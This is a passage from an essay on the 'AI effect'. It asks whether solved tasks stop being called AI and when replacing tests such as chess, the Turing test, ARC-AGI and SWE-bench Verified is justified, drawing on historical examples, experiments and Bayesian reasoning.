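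Machines were already doing ballistics and accounting when AI got its name in 1955, and the field's founders mostly left both out from the start. For these two tasks, that history is evidence against the claim in Premise 4 that they were excluded because the standard moved after each success. Researchers and the public did later stop treating some tasks, such as chess, as signs of intelligence once programs had mastered them, but those tasks had been part of the field from the beginning.

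But the founders were a small group, and other people may have used the words more broadly. People commonly called computers brains for a long time. One mail-order company sold a digital logic kit as a "genuine brain machine", and Simon, who had read Berkeley's book, bought one and built it. In 1961 Kempf denied that computers were electronic brains, presumably because people had been calling them that.

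By 1964 the press was separating AI from computing in general. Burck calls electronic computers in general the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence in human beings. But he describes AI as a research effort with its own projects, such as programs that play draughts, prove theorems, answer questions about baseball and compose music. He says businesses own the great majority of computers, yet his examples of AI don't include payroll or billing. He writes that the ability to gather and sort information should surprise no one. He also notes that many researchers disliked the name "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain.

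IBM dominated the market for accounting machines and had the most to gain from presenting payroll as machine intelligence, but it had little enthusiasm for the name either. Rochester and his colleagues there had helped to start the field, and McCarthy spent time in the company's laboratories after the workshop. According to the National Research Council, IBM's interest then cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. IBM may have been acting out of commercial caution rather than any view about intelligence.

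Early computers did lose the name "brain" or "thinking machine". Berkeley called them that in 1949, and newspaper readers and hobbyists knew the name well, but by the mid-1960s it was fading. Someone who counts early computing as progress toward AI can fairly say that the standard moved. But people had disputed the name from the beginning, and it faded for payroll machines and firing tables when their capabilities had hardly changed.

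## Why solved tasks stop being called AI

According to Premise 4, computers lose names such as "thinking machine" because of the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines the effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. By this definition, the AI effect explains a lost name only if people first thought the task required intelligence and then changed their minds because a machine succeeded at it.

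Writers also use the name for looser complaints, so three claims often get run together:

- People stop thinking that the task needs intelligence.
- People stop calling the technique AI.
- People stop giving the field of AI credit for the achievement.

People can stop calling a program AI without deciding that its task takes no intelligence, as with route finding. Most drivers would probably still say that planning a route across a strange city takes some intelligence. Few of them call a navigation program AI, and fewer still know that a laboratory published A*, a route-finding algorithm, while working on a robot. This example doesn't support premise 4, which requires people to have changed their minds about the task.

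### What Turing, Tesler and others said

Alan Turing described something close to the AI effect in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". We are unlikely to think it intelligent if we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan behind it. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

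Turing tried this informally with chess. A weak player in one room played against someone in another, who was either a second weak player or a person following written rules for choosing moves. The first player could find it hard to tell which he faced, while the person following the rules could hardly have been in doubt. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot concludes that for Turing intelligence lies partly in the observer's response. Gonçalves takes the remark more as a warning that experts may explain intelligence away, and thinks this is one reason Turing later wanted ordinary people as judges. On both readings, people change their judgement because of what they have learned about the machine, whether or not it has succeeded at anything new.

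The best-known version is Tesler's theorem. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says on the *CV* page of his website that his words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about what gets called AI, and it follows from Rich's definition of AI. Tesler was describing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence. He adds that they treat animals the same way, deciding that whatever an animal can do must not be intelligence. His date and wording rest on his own memory, but he had experience of both AI and word processing, having worked at Stanford's AI laboratory and later helped to design a word processor at Xerox.

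Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that critics greeted each solved problem by denying that it had taken thought. She also called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed the practical successes and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a point close to Turing's remark when he told *Wired* in 2002 that people dismiss a piece of intelligence as just computation once researchers have figured it out. Marvin Minsky observed that AI's successful ideas tend to grow into separate disciplines.

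These witnesses are experienced, but most worked in AI and had some reason to feel that their field got too little credit. None of them counted how many solved problems stopped being called AI and how many didn't.

### Why people might change their minds

Turing and Brooks suggest that solved tasks stop being called AI because explanation removes the mystery. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a survey, two years after the release of ChatGPT, in which most researchers did not accept that current systems are intelligent. This fits the idea that knowing how a thing works makes it less impressive. However, respondents who wanted to create intelligent systems were more willing to call today's systems intelligent. They presumably know just as well how the systems work, so knowledge can't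 be the only cause.

Explaining how a program does a task may also show people that the task can be done without much intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, says that tasks often stop counting as AI when someone solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". Designers usually build a lot of knowledge of the task into the program, so he thinks it fair to say that a test of such a program measures its designers. When people stop calling such a task AI for this reason, they haven't simply raised the standard because a machine met it.

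Successful methods also move into other fields. In *Machine Intelligence*, a column for librarians, Kurzweil (1991) complained about articles called "Whatever Happened to Artificial Intelligence?" By then, heart monitors gave their own diagnoses, and programs initiated most trades in financial markets. He compared the writers to people standing in a rain forest and asking where all the species are, with a hundred species of ant within fifty feet. He thought Turing had predicted that nobody would notice, but Turing predicted nearly the reverse, that educated people would come to accept talk of thinking machines. Kurzweil also called so many things "intelligent", even communications protocols, that it is hard to tell which programs he would have left out.

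Tesler's explanation, that people defend what makes them special, has prompted the most careful experiments. Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants. The researchers listed twenty human attributes and had 200 people rate how capable humans and AI were of each (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, written for Stanford's business school). The raters put AI close to humans on ten, including doing computations, implementing rules, using logic and remembering things. They put it far behind on the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

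About 800 other people then read an article, either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that machines lack. The result held in later studies that tested whether people were just reacting to a humanlike description of something non-human, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Simply mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

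Contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, people did not mark down the attributes they share with AI. Those who had just read about clever machines considered logic and computation as essential to being human as everyone else did. This is a problem for premise 4. Santoro and Monin call their result the "AI effect", but they asked what is essential to being human, and someone can think love more essential than arithmetic without having any view on whether arithmetic takes intelligence. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they write that calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence, but their experiments did not test that claim. A defender can answer that computation still fell behind the other attributes in relative terms, and that reading one article is little exposure compared with decades of living among computers. Both points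 are reasonable, but the main prediction still lacks support.

Other experiments have found mixed effects. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that contact with humanlike agents makes people judge other people as less human. When the agents have abilities that people can't have, the effect reverses, and people see a sharper contrast between humans and machines. ENIAC's speed at arithmetic might be such an ability, though applying a study of modern consumers to it is a stretch. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, also find that the attributes people consider uniquely human don't all shift in the same direction.

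Solved tasks may lose the AI label as much because of money as because of pride. The British government cut funding for AI after a critical report in 1973, and American military funding fell later in the decade. Researchers turned to industry, and AI companies boomed in the 1980s and then collapsed. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis, studies these companies through press archives and more than twenty interviews with founders, engineers, advisers and others. The companies included Symbolics, which made computers specially for AI programs, and Teknowledge, which sold expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from specialists).

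Phillips reports that participants said they would no longer even call a successful program AI, and she links this to the number of failures. If most products sold as AI disappoint, people come to associate the name with disappointing products, without having to change their view of what takes intelligence. The evidence is fairly thin, since she doesn't count how many people said this, and she chose the period largely because so many firms had failed. She blames the failures on inexperienced managers, confused business models and products that didn't work with customers' existing computers.

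Her interviews show insiders declining to call successes AI. There is also some testimony for a slightly different practice, in which firms hid the name to win customers or funding. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like dreamers. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a later part of Haigh's series in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thought many machine-learning experts would be irritated to have their work called AI because they associated the term with a "long list of failed ideas". None of this can explain why ballistics and payroll are not called AI, since they were already outside the field before it had any failures.

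### Reading print and solving integrals

Optical character recognition, which converts printed or written characters into text a computer can use, began as a problem about intelligence. David Shepard built a reading machine in 1951 and founded the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation. In the mid-1950s the company supplied *Reader's Digest* with a machine that turned typed sales reports into punched cards. AI researchers took up the same problem and called it pattern recognition.

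A simple way to recognise a letter is to lay a grid over it and compare the dark squares with stored patterns:

| | T | I | Faded T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ■ ■ ■ | □ ■ □ | ■ ■ □ |
| Middle row | □ ■ □ | □ ■ □ | □ ■ □ |
| Bottom row | □ ■ □ | □ ■ □ | □ ■ □ |

The faded letter matches both the stored T and the stored I in eight squares out of nine, so the program can't choose between them. A person reading "_HE SHIPMENT" sees a T at once because "IHE" isn't a word. Programs therefore had to handle damaged letters and different typefaces, and use some information about which letters go together. Kurzweil's company sold a machine in the 1970s that read ordinary print aloud to blind people. Twenty years later, character recognition came with cheap scanners, and buyers thought of it as scanner software.

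Reading machines partly changed how people thought about reading, which they used to see as one ability. Recognising letters came to look mechanical, while understanding the page still seems to take intelligence. The distinction is real, since a machine can read a contract aloud without understanding what the signatory has promised, but few people had much reason to draw it before these machines existed.

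Symbolic integration moved further. Integrating a formula means finding another formula whose rate of change it describes. Students find this hard because there are several methods and a wrong choice doesn't produce an answer. For example, a student can try to integrate *x* × *eˣ*, where *eˣ* is a function equal to its own rate of change, with a rule for products that integrates one factor and differentiates the other. Differentiating *x* leaves only *eˣ* to integrate, and the answer is *x* × *eˣ* − *eˣ*. Differentiating *eˣ* instead leaves ½*x*² × *eˣ*, which is harder to integrate than the original.

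In 1961 James Slagle, a student of Minsky's, wrote a program called SAINT that tried such methods and used rules of thumb to drop the unpromising ones. It solved 52 of the 54 problems it attempted from MIT's first-year calculus examinations. *Computers and Thought* included his paper, so the task was considered part of AI. Joel Moses, another of Minsky's students, then wrote a program that recognised problem types and needed much less trial and error. In 1969 the mathematician Robert Risch published a procedure that works for a wide class of formulas, determining whether an answer of the ordinary kind exists and finding it if it does. The work became computer algebra, with its own conferences and commercial packages, much as Minsky's remark describes.

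In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Hofstadter says that if integration is a mark of intelligence, "then AI already exists", because programs outdo the best people in most cases. He thought people had been naive about which abilities would prove intelligence. Integration is a good example of a technique that is no longer called AI and that the field no longer gets credit for. It is less clear that people think less of the task itself, since a student who can integrate difficult formulas by hand still gets good marks and probably still seems clever.

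### How well the three milestones fit

Ballistics is the weakest example of a solved task that stopped being called AI. The Army's printed forms had set out every step of calculating a firing table since the early 1920s, so the method was already fully understood when machines took over. Calculation had also lost most of its prestige by then. The technique never lost the AI label, because the field had never claimed it.

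Bookkeeping is similar, except that reading cheques was a problem for AI. Magnetic ink let machines read the account numbers, but people still wrote the amounts by hand. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a neural-network system that read several million cheques a day. They called the work document recognition, and for years people regarded the solution as banking equipment.

Word processing provides the best example in its spelling and grammar checkers, which came partly from AI laboratories. Nobody seems to have thought the earlier machines, which stored and retyped pages, were intelligent. Ralph Gorin wrote an early spelling checker at Stanford's AI laboratory in 1971. Looking up words in a list is so simple that the checker may be linked to AI mainly because of where it was written, as with A*.

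Grammar is harder to check. In "The invoice for the chairs were late", a program that compares the verb with the nearest noun finds "chairs were" and misses the mistake. To catch it, a program has to work out that "invoice" is the subject. Getting machines to use language had been a goal of AI since the Dartmouth proposal, and researchers working on computer analysis of language at IBM and later Microsoft built programs to find such errors. Microsoft put one into Word in 1997, and users came to treat its underlining as a feature of the word processor, which they often found irritating.

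| Task | AI problem before machines did it well? | Did people think less of the task afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing tables | No | Mostly beforehand |
| Ledgers and payroll | No | Mostly beforehand |
| Reading handwritten cheques | Yes | Probably, for recognising the figures |
| Storing and retyping text | No | Little sign of it |
| Checking grammar | Yes | Probably |

The pattern fits tasks that AI researchers had worked on, but not the tasks that computers took over in the 1940s and 1950s. The entries marked "probably" are guesses based on how people talk about these products, since nobody seems to have asked users before and after.

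### When ordinary software gets the label

People now often extend the AI label rather than withdraw it. Neural networks like those that read the cheques are a standard example of AI today, although the method is no more mysterious than it was. According to Communications of the ACM, the name came back because "machine learning" sounds technical, whereas everyone knows artificial intelligence from films. Wooldridge had insisted that internet chatbots running on canned scripts "are not AI", but most people now use the term to mean chatbots, though of a very different kind.

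Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals about what AI means to them. They say, as background rather than as something they measured, that entrepreneurs, journalists and others use the term to attract attention to their work, and that this may leave it with less meaning. The London investment firm MMC Ventures tried to measure this in 2019. It reviewed 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40 per cent of them. Third parties had often applied the label, but the firms had little reason to object, since AI start-ups raised 15 to 50 per cent more money per round than other software companies. After the collapse of the 1980s, concern for funding had instead led people to avoid the name.

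Standards for intelligence may still be rising even as the AI label becomes easier to get. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with a friend of the author's who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. This can't be tested, but he may well be right, in which case people really have changed their minds about a task. The same people may also call a thermostat AI because it is marketed that way, but putting that label on a product, such as payroll software, does not make it more intelligent.

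## When replacing a test of intelligence is justified

If people now set a higher standard for calling a machine intelligent than they did in 1995, they may be moving the goalposts, which means replacing a standard after a machine has met it so that the success no longer counts. Or they may have learned that the old standard was poor. Premise 4 is a complaint only if the change was unfair, which depends partly on what the test was for.

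### Definitions and evidence

People can offer a test as a definition of intelligence or as evidence of it. Someone who defines intelligence as passing the test must either call any machine that passes intelligent or admit that the definition was wrong. But if passing is only evidence, people can accept the result and still doubt that the machine is intelligent. For example, a high temperature is evidence of an infection, but much weaker evidence once the doctor learns that the patient has just come out of a sauna.

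The best-known test is Turing's imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a similar game in which a man pretends to be a woman. He probably didn't mean this as a definition of thinking, though some readers take it as one. In a 1952 radio broadcast that Proudfoot quotes, Turing said he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for people to agree on a definition. The philosopher Moor defends the test as a source of evidence that later discoveries can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives his example of a machine that passes because a hidden person is controlling it.

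The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation and looks up the next one. It would pass the test, though Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence can't be defined as passing the test. But nobody can build such a machine, because the list of replies would be too long. With 1,000 possible messages at each turn, 50 turns allow 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Drew McDermott estimated that 50 exchanges would require about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. A machine that passes must therefore be doing something else, so Block's argument hardly weakens the test as evidence of intelligence. The test would be much weaker evidence if somebody could build a machine that passed by a narrow method.

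### What a win at chess was worth

For decades, many researchers expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Others hoped that serious progress on chess would produce insights and techniques for real-world problems, as Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber recall in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011).

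In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, Claude Shannon wrote that success would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, mainly by looking ahead. Suppose a program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between a reply that leaves the program 3 points ahead and one that leaves it 5 behind. After the second, the replies leave it 1 point ahead or level. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so the first move is worth −5 and the second 0, and the program plays the second. Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second this way, using chips made for chess and scoring rules that its designers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

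Deep Blue could not play draughts or discuss poetry. Hernández-Orallo thinks it reasonable to say that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. Schaul and his co-authors think the promised insights never came.

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which a win should change people's minds. Write *G* for "the machine is generally able" and *W* for "the machine wins". Then:

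P(*G* given *W*) = P(*G*) × P(*W* given *G*) ÷ [P(*G*) × P(*W* given *G*) + P(not *G*) × P(*W* given not *G*)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1 per cent of machines are generally able and that such a machine wins with probability 0.9. The answer then depends on how often a narrow machine wins. With 100,000 machines, 1,000 of them generally able, the sums are:

| | Narrow machine wins with probability 0.001 | Narrow machine wins with probability 0.5 |
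|---|---|---|
| Generally able machines that win | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Narrow machines that win | 99 of 99,000 | 49,500 of 99,000 |
| Generally able share of all winners | about 90% | about 1.8% |

Someone who shared Hofstadter's view in 1979 would have used the 0.001 column and concluded that a winning machine was very probably generally able. Anyone who knows how Deep Blue worked should use the 0.5 column, where a win barely raises that probability above the initial 1 per cent.

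Dropping chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue won would be moving the goalposts if the win were the only reason. But people could also examine the machine and see that it did nothing except play chess. Its engineers knew this before the match, so they learned nothing from the win about whether Deep Blue had general ability. Once a machine without general ability had won, though, a win by an unfamiliar machine became weaker evidence of that ability.

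The people who expected so much of chess had also been too sure that a narrow machine would almost never win. Suppose they had allowed a 10 per cent chance that someone would find a narrow method good enough to win half the time. A narrow machine's chance of winning would then have been 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.051. A win would have raised the probability of general ability to 15 per cent rather than 90, even before anyone looked inside the machine.

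### Signs of an unfair change

Replacing a test of intelligence only after a machine has passed it is suspicious, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the change is unjustified, because people often can't find a test's flaw until something passes it. The suspicion is stronger if nobody can say what was wrong with the old test, and weaker if critics had described the flaw in advance.

Replacing a test is harder to justify if no possible result would satisfy the new one. Defining intelligence as "whatever hasn't been done yet" sets such a standard, because anything a machine achieves stops counting. The Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2001, comes close. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat and its designer cannot explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can explain every detail of what a long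 program does. Plenty of dull programs would therefore pass if designers had to explain every detail. If a rough explanation is enough, perhaps no machine will ever pass, because designers can usually give one.

Some standards are so strict that people would fail them too. In 1990 Robert French suggested identifying machines by asking about made-up words, such as whether "Flugly" is a good name for a teddy bear. He expected people from the same culture to agree that it is. At least one of the encyclopedia article's authors thinks the name entirely inappropriate, so a person could fail this test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an online test in which interrogators judged real people to be human only 66 per cent of the time, so a critic who insists that a machine must convince every interrogator is setting a standard that people don't meet.

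### Whether the cycle ever ends

Some critics think the pattern matters more than the merits of any one change. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to have no mechanical solution, and someone else writes a program that passes it. People then see how the program works, decide that the test never required intelligence, and look for another. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, describes a similar pattern with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. The best models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but soon after they start to make headway it is saturated, meaning that the best scores are near the maximum. If every change has a good reason but no machine ever gets credit, the reasons start to look like excuses.

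The usual reply is that people learned something from each test they replaced. They learned from chess that a machine can plan well in a small closed world without being able to reason about anything else. In 1984 a publisher released a book by a program called Racter, which wrote short, odd passages about jackals and crows. The book attracted interest only because a computer had written it, so "the first book by a machine" turned out to be a bad milestone. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but according to Second Thoughts in 2023, it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. The exam is a reasonable guide to what people can do because they can't memorise as much of the written record as GPT-4 can.

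This answers the charge of bad faith, but someone who learns from every test can still be unfair by treating each success as no evidence of general ability. In the 0.5 column of the chess example, a win is still 1.8 times as likely for a generally able machine as for a narrow one. If one machine passed five unrelated tests of that strength, without anyone rebuilding it, the probability that it was generally able would rise from 1 to 16 per cent. After ten tests it would be 78 per cent. If ten different machines passed one test each, the probability for each would rise to only 1.8 per cent. The critics therefore have a better case about recent systems, which can attempt many kinds of test, than about chess computers and cheque readers.

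Better tests might end the cycle, but they are hard to design. Second Thoughts recommends testing machines on real work rather than artificial problems, but finds that real work changes as machines take it over. For example, a machine that fixed every easy fault in public software would leave only the hard ones, so the share of open faults it could fix would stay close to zero however good it became.

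### The Turing test since 2023

Philosophers were criticising the Turing test long before any machine did well at it. In 1964 Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. He argued that thinking involves many abilities besides success at one game. Robert French complained that the test detects only a culturally human kind of intelligence. Stevan Harnad wanted the test to require a robot that could deal with the physical world as well as with text. People who now say that passing the test doesn't show intelligence may be repeating an old objection rather than reacting to a machine's success.

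*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the clearest success so far. Jones and Bergen tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a simple script, and three large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Interrogators saw a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, they had five minutes to chat with both, and then had to say which was the human, how confident they were and why. Some of the models were told to play a particular sort of person.

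| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a person | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without the role | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did when it played its role. Even when it played no role, interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning, so his date was about 25 years too early. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70 per cent figure was part of a forecast, not the condition for passing.

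The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* plays the result down, partly because the model had instructions to misspell words, know little and be bad at maths. That is a poor reason to discount the result, since Turing himself wrote that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being given away by its accuracy. In his sample conversation, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100.

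The scores at the bottom of the table are a better reason to replace the test. ELIZA mostly turns people's own sentences back into questions, while GPT-4o can translate, summarise and write programs, yet they scored about the same. A test with that result is a poor measure of how much a machine can do, at least when it lasts five minutes. By Bayes' rule, a pass is weak evidence of broad ability because narrow machines are too likely to fool people. ELIZA's score would support this conclusion even if GPT-4.5 had failed.

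UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He and Jones did not reach this view only after a machine had passed. They had drawn a similar conclusion in 2023, when GPT-4 was still doing worse than people. Interrogators then relied mainly on language style and on social and emotional traits, so intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.

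A longer test would be stronger evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests many long sessions, with skilled interrogators and skilled human opponents, and argues that a machine that kept winning would need a wide range of abilities. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed an unrestricted version. People who dismiss the five-minute results could say now what result in a longer test would change their minds. If they can't name one, they are hardly treating the test as evidence.

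Newer studies have mostly broadened the test instead. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports in its title that a language model has passed in Finland. The experiment was in Finnish, and only 36 people completed it. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, late October 2026) covers conversation, image captions, colour estimation and other tasks, using 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges. Good performance across several tasks is harder to explain by a single trick, but these tests still measure how well a machine imitates people.

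### ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Verified

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The early puzzles are pairs of coloured grids. If, for instance, a blue square becomes a whole blue row in every pair, the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version uses small games without instructions.

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI took years to rise. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles, and OpenAI now reports 98.5 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, leading systems started in the low single digits and passed 75 per cent within a year. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best score was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent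 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, showing it the game and passing back its moves. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and with it Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The foundation's Provider Adapter harness also let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing the information a model works with over a long session, which raised its score to 99.9 per cent. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web's headline attributed OpenAI's "AGI number" to the harness rather than the model.

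The lower figure is clearly better for comparing models, and the foundation uses it for that. It is less clearly the right one for judging what a machine can do, since people who play a long game are usually free to take notes. If OpenAI built those features with games like these in mind, rather than for long tasks in general, part of the credit belongs to the engineers, as it did with Deep Blue.

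The foundation has released harder versions of its test as machines improved at the old ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair replacement, though it may look like moving the goalposts, because people can solve every game in it and Astra's results show that a machine can do well at it too. Scores on the earlier versions still count, just as first-year exam results still count after a second-year exam, so it would be unfair to cite ARC-AGI-3 as proof that solving the earlier puzzles meant nothing.

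Some of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which is a different problem. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model proposes a fix for each, and automatic checks decide whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, published an audit and said that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82, had checks that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, rated the test "Flawed" in September.

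These are good reasons to drop a test, regardless of who scores higher. The test could mark an expert programmer's correct work as wrong and credit a model for remembering an answer. The leak was also predictable, since Second Thoughts had warned in 2023 that the solutions to any fixed set of software problems might end up in training data. Automatic checks can also be too lenient. Obsolete reports a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed. These faults can make scores too high or too low, so they don't support the conclusion that the models can't program.

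### Whether anyone proposed the early milestones as tests

Nobody seems to have proposed calculating firing tables, running payroll or retyping documents as a test of machine intelligence. It is hard to be sure, but the most likely candidates were not such tests. Berkeley counted computers as thinking machines under a definition that existing computers already met, so he wasn't setting them a challenge. Turing did include addition in his test, but a computer that answered quickly and correctly would have revealed that it wasn't human.

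Schaul and colleagues come closest to a counterexample. They list arithmetic and memory, along with chess and theorem proving, as indicators of human intelligence that fell into disuse because machines now outperform people at them. This claim is too strong, because the Wechsler scales, among the most widely used intelligence tests, still include mental arithmetic and repeating lists of digits. Psychologists keep these tasks because people who do well at them tend to do well at other mental work, which isn't true of calculators. Success at arithmetic can therefore be evidence of a person's intelligence even though it is almost no evidence of a machine's.

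Calculating firing tables would have been a poor test of intelligence from the start. The method was already on the Army's printed forms, so a narrow machine was almost certain to succeed once its parts worked. If we use the invented figures from the chess example but assume that a narrow machine is nearly certain to succeed, a correct firing table slightly lowers the probability that the machine has general ability, to about 0.9 per cent. Employers tested job applicants on arithmetic and typing to find out who could do the work, rather than to measure their intelligence.

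## Criteria for judging progress toward machine intelligence

Getting a machine to do a task can bring machines a little nearer to intelligence even if the task is a poor test of it. Under Premise 3, it is also progress toward AI when machines take over work such as calculating trajectories, keeping accounts and typing. Whether that is true depends on the criterion of progress, meaning a stated rule for deciding whether one machine is nearer to intelligence than another. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and the same program can be a clear advance by one and worth nothing by another. Three simple programs show this: one that computes firing tables, as ENIAC did, one that runs a payroll, and a word processor whose spelling checker looks up words in a list.

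### The share of paid work that machines can do

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who co-invented the route-finding method A*, proposed judging machines by an employment test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". Under this test, progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, convention planner and housekeeping cleaner.

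The test is practical because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Jobs also vary, so a machine can't do many of them with one trick. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

All three programs count as progress by this criterion, since employers had paid people to do the work, though the word processor took over only part of a secretary's job. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each job, but simply counting jobs does not distinguish between the two approaches.

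The result depends heavily on which year's jobs are on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 workers in 1940, 1 calculates tables, 30 keep accounts and 20 retype documents. By 1980, machines can do the work of the table-maker, 25 of the bookkeepers and 10 of the typists. That is 36 of the 1,000 jobs on the 1940 list, or 3.6 per cent. But by 1980 employers no longer hire people for those 36 jobs, and 36 workers have new ones, such as programming, that the machines can't do, so the same machines can do none of the jobs on the 1980 list.

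Elaine Rich's definition of AI has the same problem, because a task stops counting as soon as machines do it better than people. Fixing the list of jobs at one year avoids this, but someone has to choose the year. With a list from 1800, when most people worked on farms, the tractor would be one of the greatest advances in AI. Nilsson can't easily exclude it, because his sample includes physical jobs. The photocopier would also count, since it eliminated a lot of retyping. He was presumably thinking only of AI programs, but if a machine must be an AI program to qualify for the test, the test can't be used to decide whether a payroll program is one.

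Economic value is also a doubtful sign of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. It also mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A payroll program sold to enough firms might earn a sizable share of that amount, but the additional sales would not make it more intelligent.

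### Performance and generality together

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. They grade a system's performance against people's and separately record whether it is narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the six levels of performance, from Level 0, "no AI", to Level 5, where a system outperforms everyone. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

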